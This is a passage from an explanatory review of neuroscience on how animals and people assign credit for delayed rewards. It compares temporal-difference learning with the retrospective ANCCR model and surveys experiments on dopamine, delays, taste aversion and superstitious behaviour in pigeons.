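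The mixture may also explain why people and animals discount steeply over the first moments of a delay and more gently after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. In the example, the average of the two estimates falls by 30% over the first second of delay but only about 10% between the tenth and eleventh. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already shown in simulations that many learners with different steady discount rates behave hyperbolically as a group. If the rates have an exponential distribution with mean m, the average weight on a reward after a delay t is exactly 1/(1 + mt), which is a hyperbola.

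In rats, the time horizon of prediction errors also varies across the striatum. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that it is longest in the lower part and gets progressively shorter towards the upper, outer part. Different parts of the striatum may therefore receive different prediction errors for the same event. The three-factor models of the previous section leave this out because they use one M for every synapse.

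### Looking back from the reward

TD learning estimates what will follow a cue. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that the brain mostly learns in the other direction, by looking back after an important event for cues that came before it. They called their model ANCCR, for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times in an hour. Ten of the tones precede a drop of sugar water, and the mouse never gets sugar water otherwise. Looking forward from the tone, the chance of a reward is only 10%. Looking back from the reward, the chance that a tone preceded it is 100%. In ANCCR the brain stores the backward figure and converts it into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

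P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

With ten rewards for every hundred tones, the probability that a reward follows a tone is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. The mouse can use this probability to decide whether to lick.

Real life is not divided into trials, so the full model uses memory traces of cues. (Its developers also call these eligibility traces, but these traces record that a cue occurred, not that a particular synapse was active.) As *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains, the model takes the average strength of a cue's trace when rewards arrive and subtracts the trace's average strength over all times. The trace of a constant sound is as strong between rewards as it is when they arrive, so the sound gets no credit.

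In TD learning, dopamine carries the size and direction of the correction to an estimate, whereas in ANCCR it signals how strongly an event appears to be causally linked to reward after accounting for other explanations. In ANCCR, dopamine release at the reward also lets the backward association change. Both accounts predict that dopamine comes to respond to a reliable cue, so the classic recordings are consistent with both.

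### How the time between rewards sets the rate of learning

The strongest evidence for looking back comes from *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). Thirsty mice, with their heads held in place, heard a quarter-second tone and got a drop of sugar water a little over a second after the tone began. Nineteen mice had about 60 seconds between trials and another nineteen had about 600. Sessions lasted about an hour, so the first group got 50 trials a day and the second got six. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once its licking between the tone and the water showed a lasting increase.

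The mice with 60-second gaps needed 94 trials on average. Those with 600-second gaps needed 8.8. Other groups filled in the range:

| Gap between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 s | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The last column is the gap multiplied by the number of trials. This total hardly changes for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds. The mice on the 60-second schedule had ten times as many pairings per hour as those on the 600-second schedule but learned no faster. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same pattern, emerging after 36 trials with 60-second gaps and after 3.6 with 600-second gaps, in both cases well before the licking. When Burke and colleagues paired a tone with a shock instead, tripling the time between shocks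 cut the number of pairings needed to about a third.

The rule does have a limit. With an hour between trials, it predicts learning within 1.3 trials, but the mice took 3.6.

Having fewer trials a day did not explain why mice with long gaps between trials learned in fewer trials. A mouse that gets six drops of water a day stays thirstier than one that gets fifty and has more nights of sleep per trial, either of which could help it learn. But when Burke and colleagues gave some mice only six trials a day and kept the 60-second gap, these mice learned as slowly per trial as those with fifty. Leaving such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials did not help either, so the advantage of long gaps was not just that mice had time to learn that the apparatus itself did not predict water. The advantage also did not depend on how often the mice heard a sound. Mice with 600-second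 gaps still learned in nine trials when they also heard an unrewarded tone about once a minute.

Some mice on the 600-second schedule also received two unannounced drops of chocolate milk in every gap. The rule would predict learning in about 27 trials if all rewards counted alike, and in 8.5 if only sugar water counted. The mice took 12, so they seem to have tracked the two drinks mostly separately.

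In these experiments, spacing the rewards further apart also spaced the tones further apart. To separate the two, Burke and colleagues kept the tones a minute apart but rewarded only half of them. These mice learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that got water after every tone, though both groups had heard roughly the same number of tones by then (87 for the half-rewarded mice). When only one tone in ten brought water, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed when every tone brought water but the tones were ten minutes apart.

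Licking matched the rule less well when rewards were unreliable. When 10% of tones were rewarded, mice needed a median of 16 rewards before they began licking at the tone, compared with eight on the 600-second schedule. Two of the ten mice on the 50% schedule never learned to lick at the tone, although their dopamine responded to it. An animal can apparently learn an association without acting on it, so behaviour alone is an unreliable measure of what a reward has changed.

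Standard models did not predict any of this because they are trial-based, meaning that each pairing changes an estimate by an amount that does not depend on how long ago the last pairing was. In the TD example above, the error at the tone reaches 0.98 by the tenth trial whether the trials are a minute or an hour apart. A modeller can add estimates for the gap between trials, so that a long wait without reward lowers the expectation before the tone and makes the tone's error larger. Burke and colleagues tried this, and the model still needed more total training when the gaps were longer. Setting the learning rate by hand to grow with the gap made TD fit the data much better, though still not as well as ANCCR. But TD updates its estimates at every moment, so the theory does not explain why the learning rate should depend on the time since the last reward.

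In ANCCR, Bayes' rule implies that the amount learned per reward should be proportional to the time between rewards. Suppose the brain estimates how common tones and rewards are from roughly the last 100 minutes. It can update those estimates all the time, but it can update the backward association only when a reward comes. With a reward every minute, there are 100 updates in that period, so each should carry about 1% of the weight. With a reward every ten minutes, there are ten, so each should carry about 10%. If the weight stayed at 1%, the backward association would reflect roughly the last 1,000 minutes, and the brain would be combining estimates from different periods.

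The derivation is elegant, but it comes from the group that developed ANCCR and chose the models to compare it with. The experiment was also very simple, since the water came whatever the mouse did and the tone was easy to hear. Burke and colleagues suspect that skills still need repetition because the learner has to make finer distinctions.

### Extra rewards with and without a warning

The strongest evidence against ANCCR comes from the experiment by Qian and colleagues. They taught mice that odour A brought water 75% of the time and odour B never did. Other trials had neither odour nor water. They then began giving water on three-quarters of these blank trials. One group got the extra water without warning, while for another a new odour, C, came before it. Odour A still brought water 75% of the time.

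When the extra water came without a cue, the mice licked less at odour A and their dopamine response to it fell. When odour C preceded the extra water, licking at odour A stayed about the same and the dopamine response fell only a little. Odour A preceded half of the rewards in both groups, so a learner that checked what came before each reward would find nearly the same pattern in both. Qian and colleagues ran ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

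TD learning can explain it through the last term of the formula. The error at odour A is γV(A) minus the expectation just before it. If water can arrive without warning at any moment, that expectation rises, so the error is smaller. If an odour always comes first, the next reward is at least a few seconds further off, so its discounted value is lower and the expectation rises less.

Whether TD predicts this result depends on how the modeller represents the gap between trials. A version with no representation of the gap predicted no change in either group, and a version that timed the gap perfectly predicted a fall in both. The most successful version assumed that the animal divides the gap into an early and a late part and grows more confident over time that it is in the late part. Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone. The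 networks developed similar internal states without anyone specifying them, which suggests that the assumption was not merely chosen to fit the data.

Qian and colleagues interpret the subtraction as a comparison with what would have happened without the cue. They point out that a similar subtraction defines the advantage of an action in reinforcement learning, a quantity also used in fine-tuning language models. ANCCR instead subtracts an average over all times. They consider this its basic flaw, because the average loses information about what the animal expects at a given moment.

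Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, reply that the mice may have treated odours A and C as alike. If a mouse learns that "some odour comes before water", then water after odour C supports that general association and partly protects what the mouse learned about odour A. Unannounced water weakens the general association. The mice in Qian's experiment did learn about odour C quickly, as expected if they were generalising. But Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that neither ANCCR nor the prediction-error models produce such generalisation on their own. They added it to ANCCR to fit a result, much as a modeller could add an adjustable learning rate to TD. Announcing the extra water with a light, which a mouse is less likely to confuse with an odour, would test their reply. If generalisation was protecting the learning about odour A,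 the protection should weaken.

Their own experiments are stronger evidence. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, brought sugar water half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without reward, until they stopped licking in response. Another group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with B trials that were still sometimes rewarded. After a period in which neither tone was rewarded, both tones again brought sugar water half the time. The first group began licking in response to tone A again within a few trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. The second group relearned the response to A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did.

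ANCCR predicts this because the share of rewards that a tone preceded changes when rewards arrive without the tone, but not when the tone plays without a reward. The clearest evidence came from a third group of mice, which had five days of unrewarded A trials, followed by separate days with only B trials. These mice also lost the memory of tone A, although the rewards that erased it came more than two days after they had stopped responding to the tone. When the researchers used light to suppress dopamine neurons at the reward on B trials, mice kept their memory of A and relearned it quickly.

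The neural network that had worked for Qian's data failed to reproduce the difference between the first two groups. Some prediction-error models instead assume that animals infer hidden contexts and store a separate memory for each. One of these models fitted the first two groups, but such models predict that the third group should have kept its memory, because the context had already changed before the rewards came.

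### Dopamine that ramps up towards a reward

In some tasks, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it has learned to expect. These dopamine ramps are hard to explain with TD learning, because a perfectly predictable reward should produce no errors along the way. By the last row of the table, for example, the error between the tone and the juice has almost vanished.

A model published in 2026 explains ramps as prediction errors by assuming that the brain estimates future reward in two ways, slowly through TD learning and quickly from a mental map of how far away the goal is. The prediction error compares a mix of both estimates for the next position with the slow estimate alone for the current position. If the slow estimates are still zero and the map gives the next three positions values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then with an equal mix, and ignoring the discount for a single step,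 the errors ramp up from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5. Simulations also learned faster this way than with ordinary TD learning, because the quick estimates helped to train the slow ones.

The ramp should fade as the slow estimates catch up. It faded in mice running back and forth between rewards at the two ends of a track, and returned when the experimenters changed the rewards. The model also fits experiments in virtual corridors, where suddenly moving a mouse closer to the goal produced a brief jump in dopamine that was larger for longer moves, as a signal of change in expected reward should. The model places the source of the quick estimates in the frontal cortex, and predicts that silencing that region's connection to the dopamine neurons would abolish ramps. Experiments have yet to test this.

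Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, offer a retrospective explanation. In ANCCR, memory traces fade faster when events come more often. If traces are short and a tone changes pitch as the reward approaches, the traces of the early pitches have largely faded by the time the reward arrives, but those of the later pitches have not. The later pitches therefore become more strongly associated with reward, and dopamine climbs.

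To test this, they played mice an eight-second tone and delivered sugar water one second after it ended. Ramps appeared only when the tone changed pitch and the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds rather than 55. When the gaps switched between long and short, the ramps appeared or disappeared on the first day. Even within a session, a longer gap tended to produce a weaker ramp on the next trial. The results were similar when mice ran down a virtual corridor, though the change was more gradual.

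Nothing in the 2026 model would make ramps depend on the gap between trials. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that the fading of ramps on the track does not fit their account well. They suggest that the animals' sense of timescale changes with experience, or that running becomes automatic, but they have not tested either idea.

### What each side still has to explain

The timing of dopamine dips is also a problem for TD learning. In the table, V(light) rises before V(tone), so a missed reward should produce a dip at least as early in training as the tone produces a burst. In the mice that Burke and colleagues rewarded half the time, the response to the tone emerged after about 25 missed rewards, but the dip emerged only after about 107. A TD model could accommodate this if animals first learned that the tone predicts water and only later learned exactly when, but it would have to give up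 the gradual backward movement of the error. The theory also requires the brain to represent each moment of a delay. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* notes that how the brain keeps track of such delays is unresolved.

ANCCR needs an independent test of generalisation between cues. It also needs to explain why its proportional rule fails when rewards are an hour apart, and to account for a circuit that appears to subtract one moment's estimate from the next, a calculation that TD learning requires and ANCCR does not.

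Memory replay might partly reconcile the two accounts. If the brain replayed earlier trials during long gaps, a mouse could learn many times from a single drop of water. Burke and colleagues doubt the simplest version of this idea, because frequent unrewarded tones should then have displaced rewarded ones in replay and slowed learning, but the tones did not slow it. The researchers add that if the brain mainly replays what led up to rewards, replay may be how it learns retrospectively.

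## How animals bridge delays longer than a few seconds

In slices of the striatum, dopamine strengthens a synapse only if it arrives within about two seconds of activity there. Yet rats can learn to press a lever for food that comes half a minute later, and to avoid a new flavour if they fall ill hours after tasting it. If the synapse's trace of its activity decayed with a time constant of one second, about two billionths of it would remain after 20 seconds. A trace that decayed much more slowly would last long enough, but the reward would then also reinforce nearly everything else the animal did in the meantime. Animals seem to bridge long delays because a cue can trigger the reward signal earlier, close to the action, or because the brain can reactivate its record of the action when the outcome arrives.

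### How learning declines with delay

Animals learn less from a reward the longer it is delayed, a decline psychologists call the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. Perin (1943), in *A Quantitative Investigation of the Delay-of-Reinforcement Gradient*, trained groups of rats with delays of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30 seconds between a response and its reward, and recorded how quickly they came to respond. Rats with a two-second delay improved more slowly than those rewarded at once, and were still slower after 50 trials. Tripp and Wickens (2024), in *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, put the half-life of the gradient at tens of seconds for natural rewards without added cues. If the half-life were 20 seconds, a reward delayed by 20 seconds would have half the effect of an immediate one, and a reward delayed by 40 seconds would have a quarter.

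A reward also affects responses before the most recent one. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients in SHR and WKY* measured how likely a rat's response was to reappear in the next interval, given how long before the reward it had occurred. The data fitted this curve:

influence = c exp(−λt) + b

Here t is the time from the response to the reward, λ is the rate of decline, and b is the chance that the response would reappear anyway. For responses made at the moment of reward, the total was about 0.62.

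In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, Cardinal and Cheung (2005) gave rats two levers. One delivered a food pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the other did nothing. All the groups learned to favour the working lever, but those with delays learned more slowly and never pressed it as often. In earlier work that Cardinal and Cheung cite, rats learned with delays of up to 32 seconds, or 64 if they already knew the chamber.

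Some of the rats had damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. These rats learned normally when food came immediately, worse than healthy rats when it came after 10 seconds, and worse still after 20. They could tell four pellets from one at least as well as healthy rats, so the damage had not made them indifferent to reward. The region seems to matter specifically for coping with delay, even though its own traces are short. Other researchers later found that dopamine has to arrive there within about two seconds.

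Johansen, Killeen and colleagues (2009), in *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD*, argue that the events filling a delay matter more than its length. If just two things could happen at each step, the ten steps before a reward could unfold in 1,024 ways. They describe an experiment in which pigeons watched a rapid series of red and green flashes and judged which colour was more common. Each flash influenced the judgement less as more flashes followed it, and had very little influence after about six. Making the gaps between flashes almost six times longer did not change this.

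Whether an animal learns from a delayed reward can depend as much on where it waits as on how long. In the thesis *Place of Delay and Interference in Long Delay Learning*, Barnes (1978) trained rats to choose one side of a T-shaped maze, with a one-minute delay before the reward. Rats that spent the minute in their home cage learned, those that spent it in the maze's start box did not, and those that spent it in a separate chamber resembling the start box had intermediate results. Lett, who supervised the thesis, had already used the home-cage method to show learning with delays of one to eight minutes, and later of an hour.

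Barnes explains these results partly through Revusky's theory of interference, in which each event during the delay can become linked to the choice or to the reward, weakening the link between choice and reward. Events in the maze interfere most because animals more readily connect things that happen in the same place. Lett tested this by holding rats in the chosen alley for 0, 15 or 60 seconds of a two-minute delay, and the longer they stayed there, the worse they did. But rats that left the alley sooner were also picked up sooner after choosing, which may have fixed the choice in memory.

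### Cues that stand in for the reward

In some early experiments, delaying food did not slow learning, apparently because the animals waited near the food. Perin recounts that Watson's animals learned to dig through sawdust for food just as easily with a 30-second delay, and that a five-minute delay did not slow maze learning in a study by Warden and Haas. In both studies, the animals waited inside the feeding compartment, beside a food dish with a perforated lid. Animals that Hamilton and Wolfe kept outside the compartment for one minute learned much less readily. Perin concluded that the compartment and the presence of the food were rewarding in themselves. They would now be called conditioned reinforcers, cues that strengthen behaviour because they have come to predict reward.

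Suppose a light comes on one second after a rat presses a lever and stays on until food arrives at 20 seconds. At first only the food triggers dopamine, which comes far too late to strengthen the synapses that produced the press. But the light is still on when the food comes, so the rat can learn that the light predicts food. As the rat learns this, the dopamine response moves to the start of the light, through the shift in prediction error described in the previous section. Dopamine now arrives one second after the press, when a trace with a one-second time constant still has 37% of its starting size. A sound that regularly comes before the light can then become reinforcing through its link to the light, which extends the chain of cues further back in time.

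Revusky pointed out that a cue needs to be present only just after the response, to reinforce it, and just before the reward, to keep its own power to reinforce. Barnes cites an experiment by Bixenstine that used punishment instead of reward. A light blinked as rats approached a food trough, signaling that eating would bring a shock after a delay. Rats that also saw the light blink for three seconds just before the shock learned to stop eating when it blinked, even though the light was off for most of the delay.

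In 1948 Grice tested what happens without a helpful cue. His rats chose between a black alley and a white one, and the correct colour kept changing sides, so remembering a left or right turn did not help. After either choice they waited in the same kind of grey chamber. Learning slowed sharply with delays of a few seconds and largely failed at ten. The rats could still come to associate the chamber with food, but it followed both correct and incorrect choices, so any reinforcing power it gained would strengthen both.

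Psychologists went too far when, as Barnes reports, they took this result and a similar one by Perkins as proof that animals cannot learn unless a reward or a conditioned reinforcer immediately follows the response. In 1993 Critchfield and Lattal (abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*) found that animals learned to break a light beam for delayed food, and concluded that learning may not depend on an immediate external signal. Tripp and Wickens reply that the animal's own response, or the delay itself, can serve as the cue. This is plausible but hard to test, because an experimenter cannot remove a rat's sense of what it has just done.

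Better evidence comes from experiments that reward animals by stimulating their dopamine neurons directly. Food usually comes with warning signs, such as the click of the dispenser, but stimulation through an electrode has none. Tripp and Wickens note that a delay of as little as one second weakens learning when stimulation is the reward, which is close to what we would expect from the synaptic measurements. They also describe a strain of rats, originally bred for high blood pressure, that is less drawn to reward cues than other strains and copes worse with delay. They suggest that the dopamine response doesn't move fully to the cue in these rats, though the strain is unusual in other ways too.

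A cue that acts as a conditioned reinforcer strengthens whatever the animal did shortly before it. This works well if only the useful action produces the cue. But a cue that happens to follow an idle movement will strengthen that movement, and animals can also come to want a cue for its own sake.

### Reactivating an earlier experience

If the brain could repeat its earlier activity when the outcome arrives, a short-lived synaptic trace would be enough to link the two. The best-known candidate for this is replay in the hippocampus. Place cells fire one after another as a rat runs along a track. When the rat stops, they often fire again in the same order or in reverse, compressing a run of several seconds into a fraction of a second. If a reward signal came during the replay, it could reach the synapses for the whole route while their traces were fresh, and credit would go to whatever the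 brain had replayed.

However, rats do not always need the hippocampus to bridge a delay. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats with hippocampal damage pressed a lever less than healthy rats when food came immediately, but just as much when it was delayed by 10 or 20 seconds. Delay therefore harmed their learning less. Replay in the hippocampus may still help animals learn routes, where the order of places matters, but it cannot be the general explanation for learning over tens of seconds.

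Animals bridge the longest delays when learning about food. Barnes cites a 1967 experiment in which Smith and Roll let rats drink water sweetened with saccharin and later made them ill with X-rays. The rats strongly avoided saccharin afterwards, even when the illness came six hours after the drink. Animals can learn this kind of avoidance from a single pairing of a taste with illness.

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, looked for where the brain links a flavour to the illness that follows it. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and, 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Two days later, mice for which the flavour had been new avoided it, while mice that had already drunk it safely on four days still preferred it to water. Maps of active neurons across the whole brain showed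 that a network in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, was more active in mice given the new flavour than in mice already familiar with it. This was true while they drank, while they were ill and when they tasted the flavour again.

Recordings from individual neurons in the central amygdala suggested that the link forms when illness reactivates the neurons that responded to the flavour. The researchers had also considered that these neurons might stay active until the illness came, or that the illness might activate other neurons that later joined the memory. While the mice drank, 34% of the neurons responded to the new flavour and 11% to water. Almost all of them then quietened. Half an hour later, the researchers stimulated the hindbrain neurons that signal illness. Each burst reactivated the flavour neurons but barely affected those that had responded to water. Lithium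 had a similar effect. The flavour neurons that reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour days later.

Destroying the hindbrain neurons eliminated this selective reactivation and impaired learning. But it also removed much of the illness signal, so the result does not prove that reactivation causes the learning.

Something must also mark the flavour neurons during the quiet half hour. Zimmerman and colleagues found that a new flavour, unlike a familiar one, raised the activity of an enzyme called PKA in the amygdala for tens of seconds. They suggest that PKA's later effects on the cell make the neurons easier to reactivate, as a kind of eligibility trace. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, point to a different chemical, acetylcholine, which reaches the amygdala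 when the animal drinks something new and again when it falls ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made amygdala neurons more responsive for long enough to help bridge the gap. Genetically reducing its supply impaired the learning. The two mechanisms could work together. It is still unknown how well the illness signal can pick out one new flavour among several, because the mice in the recordings had only one new flavour and plain water.

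What an animal learns depends on the kind of event too. Garcia and Koelling gave rats sweet water while a light flashed and a device clicked. Some rats later became ill and others received a shock to the feet. The ill rats then avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. This innate preparedness may help explain why the delay can be so long. The animal hardly considers the many sights and sounds in the hours before an illness as causes, so they interfere little with learning about the taste.

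Animals therefore attribute illness to a recent taste, preferably a new one. This rule is sensible for an animal that eats many things, but it led the mice in the Kool-Aid experiment to associate their illness with a harmless drink when the injection had caused it. An animal following the rule would also tend not to blame a familiar food that had gone bad.

### Causal beliefs in people

People can choose what to credit by reasoning about causes. Johansen and colleagues give the example of a child who thinks, "Last time when I did my homework, I got a smile from the teacher". A rule like this can connect events over any delay, as long as the child remembers and uses it.

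In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 people to study this kind of credit. On each trial, participants chose between two abstract shapes and won one of two gift cards. Each shape could lead to either card, with probabilities that changed slowly. The cards' point values also changed from trial to trial, so participants had to keep track of which shape tended to produce which card.

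In one condition, the card that appeared four to eight seconds after a choice was the result of that choice. In the other, it was the result of the previous choice, so participants had to make each new choice before seeing the outcome of the last one. Participants knew which condition they were in, and their later choices showed that they mostly credited the right shape in both, though less precisely in the second.

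The researchers then trained a computer program to recognise a person's chosen shape from patterns of brain activity. When cards followed directly from the latest choice, the program could identify that choice from activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus as the card appeared. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had left monkeys unable to tie a reward to the choice that produced it. In the harder condition, the same analysis found no reliable sign of the responsible choice anywhere in the brain.

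There was indirect evidence for it, however. While a card from an earlier choice was on the screen, activity in the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, showed which choice's outcome had yet to appear. The clearer this pattern was, the clearer the pattern for the same choice was in the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus when its own card appeared. A second program, trained on brain activity recorded while participants simply looked at the shapes, also detected the shape that had led to the outcome in the hippocampus when that card appeared. Brain scans of 20 people cannot establish that the frontopolar cortex causes the later pattern, but the results fit a process in which people hold a choice in mind and bring it back when its outcome arrives.

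Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, compared this kind of structured credit with a fading trace. Their 142 participants chose between pairs of symbols. Half the symbols paid at once and half paid two trials later. Suppose that on trial 3 a person receives 1 point from the latest choice and 4 points from the choice on trial 1, while the choice on trial 2 has yet to pay. A trace that halves with each trial, applied to the total of 5 points, would divide the credit very differently from a rule that follows the task's structure:

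| Choice | Points it produced so far | Credit from fading trace | Credit from structured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Trial 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Participants saw the immediate and delayed points separately in one session and only their total in another. When the points were separate, the structured model predicted their choices better. After choosing a symbol that paid late, participants were 21 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose it again if the feedback two trials later was positive than if it was negative. The immediate feedback, which the symbol had not produced, changed that likelihood by only 4 to 13 percentage points. When participants saw only totals, the immediate and later feedback had about the same influence, so people seem to credit their most recent choice when they cannot see which choice earned the points.

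People can also credit something they never saw. Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021), in *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, taught 40 participants the favourite animal and vegetable of each of four people. Participants then repeatedly chose one of two people, and that person's animal and vegetable each brought a coin or nothing. Sometimes a curtain hid one of these items, but participants could work out what it was. Their later choices showed that they credited the hidden item. When they had to work backwards to identify it, the extra effort reduced the credit they gave to the visible item but not to the hidden one, though the statistical evidence for this was modest.

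Such inferences can affect habits as well as deliberate plans. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, people chose a pair of objects, and a "ghost" secretly picked one of the two. People could infer which one from what happened next. An ordinary trace would mark both objects equally, but people gave more credit to the one they inferred the ghost had picked. This credit went into the simple kind of learning that repeats whatever was rewarded before, without using a model of why it was rewarded.

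When people assign credit for a reward based on what they believe caused it, a mistaken belief can lead them to credit the wrong choice. Someone in the gift-card experiment who wrongly thought that every card came from the latest choice could remember each choice perfectly and still learn about the wrong shape from every card. A fading trace also leads to mistakes, but many of them average out because the irrelevant actions before a reward tend to vary, whereas a false belief can misplace credit in the same way every time. If the credit also shapes habits, some of those habits may remain after the person has corrected the belief.

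Maulhardt and colleagues found signs that an early misunderstanding can last. People who first saw separate points chose the better symbol 71% of the time, and 65% when they later saw only totals. People who first saw only totals chose it 61% of the time, and this rose to only 64% when they later saw separate points, although they then had the same information as the other group had when it scored 71%. Tiredness in the second session could explain part of that gap, but the other group was just as far into the experiment when it scored 65% with only totals, which is the harder version.

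## Which behaviours delayed reward strengthens in animals

When an action brings a mouse reward, dopamine at first strengthens that action, similar movements, and whatever the mouse did just beforehand. Repetition then narrows this effect to the movement that brings the reward. But some useless behaviour persists. Pigeons will peck at a light even when pecking makes them lose food, and a well-practised response may come to depend more on repetition than on reward.

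### From many movements to one

For each mouse, Tang and colleagues picked one of the spontaneous movements they had catalogued and rewarded it. Whenever the mouse's motion sensor detected that movement, a computer switched on a laser for 0.6 seconds. In 15 mice, the light stimulated dopamine neurons that were sensitive to it. Ten control mice got the same light, but their dopamine neurons could not respond to it. The stimulation released dopamine in the striatum much as a drop of sugar water does in a hungry mouse, without the mouse having to go anywhere, press anything or eat.

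After 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice made the chosen movement measurably more often. They also made similar movements more often and very different ones less often. With more training, many of the similar movements became less common again and the chosen one came to dominate. The laser fired for the wrong movement only about once in 98,000 times, so the similar movements did not increase because they were being rewarded by mistake. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of neurons in the striatum, so dopamine that strengthens one also partly strengthens the others.

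Timing mattered as well as similarity. The researchers looked for pairs of successive movements that, before training, had tended to occur at a particular time relative to the chosen movement. In the first session, pairs typical of the 1.2 seconds before the stimulation, or of the stimulation itself, became more frequent, but pairs typical of the period afterwards did not. The stimulation therefore reinforced movements that had already happened, as the experiments on synapses would lead us to expect. The exact figure partly reflects the 1.2-second windows the researchers used in their analysis, and they describe the reach of the effect more loosely as a few seconds.

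Repetition could correct the misplaced credit because only the chosen movement came before every stimulation. But a mouse can make only one movement at a time, so other movements may have become rarer partly because the chosen one left less time for them. The laser also triggered dopamine release no matter how well the mouse could predict it, whereas the dopamine response to food usually shrinks as the food becomes expected. Learning from food might therefore narrow to the movement that earns it at a different speed.

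### Two movements in order

In a second experiment, 15 untrained mice had to make two particular movements in the right order, with any other movements and any length of time in between. For each mouse, the researchers chose a pair that it naturally performed between 2 and 10 seconds apart.

Fourteen of the 15 mice learned the sequence, and those whose two movements naturally occurred close together in time learned it faster. In the slower mice, the movement nearest the dopamine became more frequent than similar movements before the earlier movement did. Meanwhile, the typical gap between the two movements shrank. Once it fell below about 2 to 4 seconds, these mice tended to start performing the sequence much more often, and the earlier movement then became more frequent than similar movements too.

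Tang and colleagues conclude that dopamine could not effectively reinforce the earlier movement until that movement regularly fell within those few seconds. The later movement might also have come to predict dopamine and so become a conditioned reinforcer for the earlier one, which this experiment does not rule out. In either case, the mice learned the sequence from its end backwards, and for several sessions some of them had refined only the later movement, which did not produce dopamine on its own.

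### Dopamine without any reward

Dopamine also shapes behaviour when no reward is on offer. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, filmed mice in a dark, empty arena and divided their behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as a rear or a turn, each typically lasting about 0.4 seconds. Dopamine in the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum rose briefly during almost every syllable, by roughly as much as when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. If a large rise happened to accompany a particular type of rear, the mouse made that movement more often over the next several minutes.

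To test whether dopamine caused the change, the researchers used light to release extra dopamine during a chosen syllable, in amounts that matched the natural rises. The mice used that syllable more, and kept doing so in later sessions without the light. Triggering the extra dopamine only during the fastest quarter of a syllable's performances made later ones faster, and triggering it only during the slowest quarter made them slower. Dopamine can therefore reinforce how an animal performs a movement as well as its choice to make it.

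Unlike Tang and colleagues, they found no effect on other syllables. Their stimulation was weaker than Tang's, was confined to one part of the striatum and rarely outlasted the chosen syllable. Any of these differences could explain the narrower effect. So the broad early effect in Tang's mice may depend on how much dopamine arrives and where, and may not be a fixed feature of learning.

Only some of the mice learned, mostly those whose behaviour already followed their natural dopamine closely. Syllables that normally came with large dopamine rises were easier to reinforce, apparently because the natural and artificial dopamine added together.

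### Superstition in pigeons

If credit depends only on timing, an animal should sometimes learn a ritual by coincidence. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) gave hungry pigeons five seconds of access to food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned anticlockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner argued that whatever a bird happens to be doing when food arrives becomes more frequent, which makes the bird more likely to be doing it when food next arrives.

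One of Skinner's birds learned to hop from side to side while receiving free food. After the food stopped, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it largely stopped. The hopping came back when the free food resumed. After Skinner extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the food, the bird began walking around the cage instead. Skinner took the variety of routines as evidence that their form was accidental.

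Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but recorded what the birds did in each second between meals. Early in the interval, each of the four pigeons did various things, such as circling or flapping its wings. Towards the end, it settled into one activity that lasted until the food came. In the first few sessions, three of the birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were usually doing this when food arrived. This behaviour later stopped abruptly, although on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. All four birds eventually pecked at the wall around the opening instead. One switched to pecking between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session.

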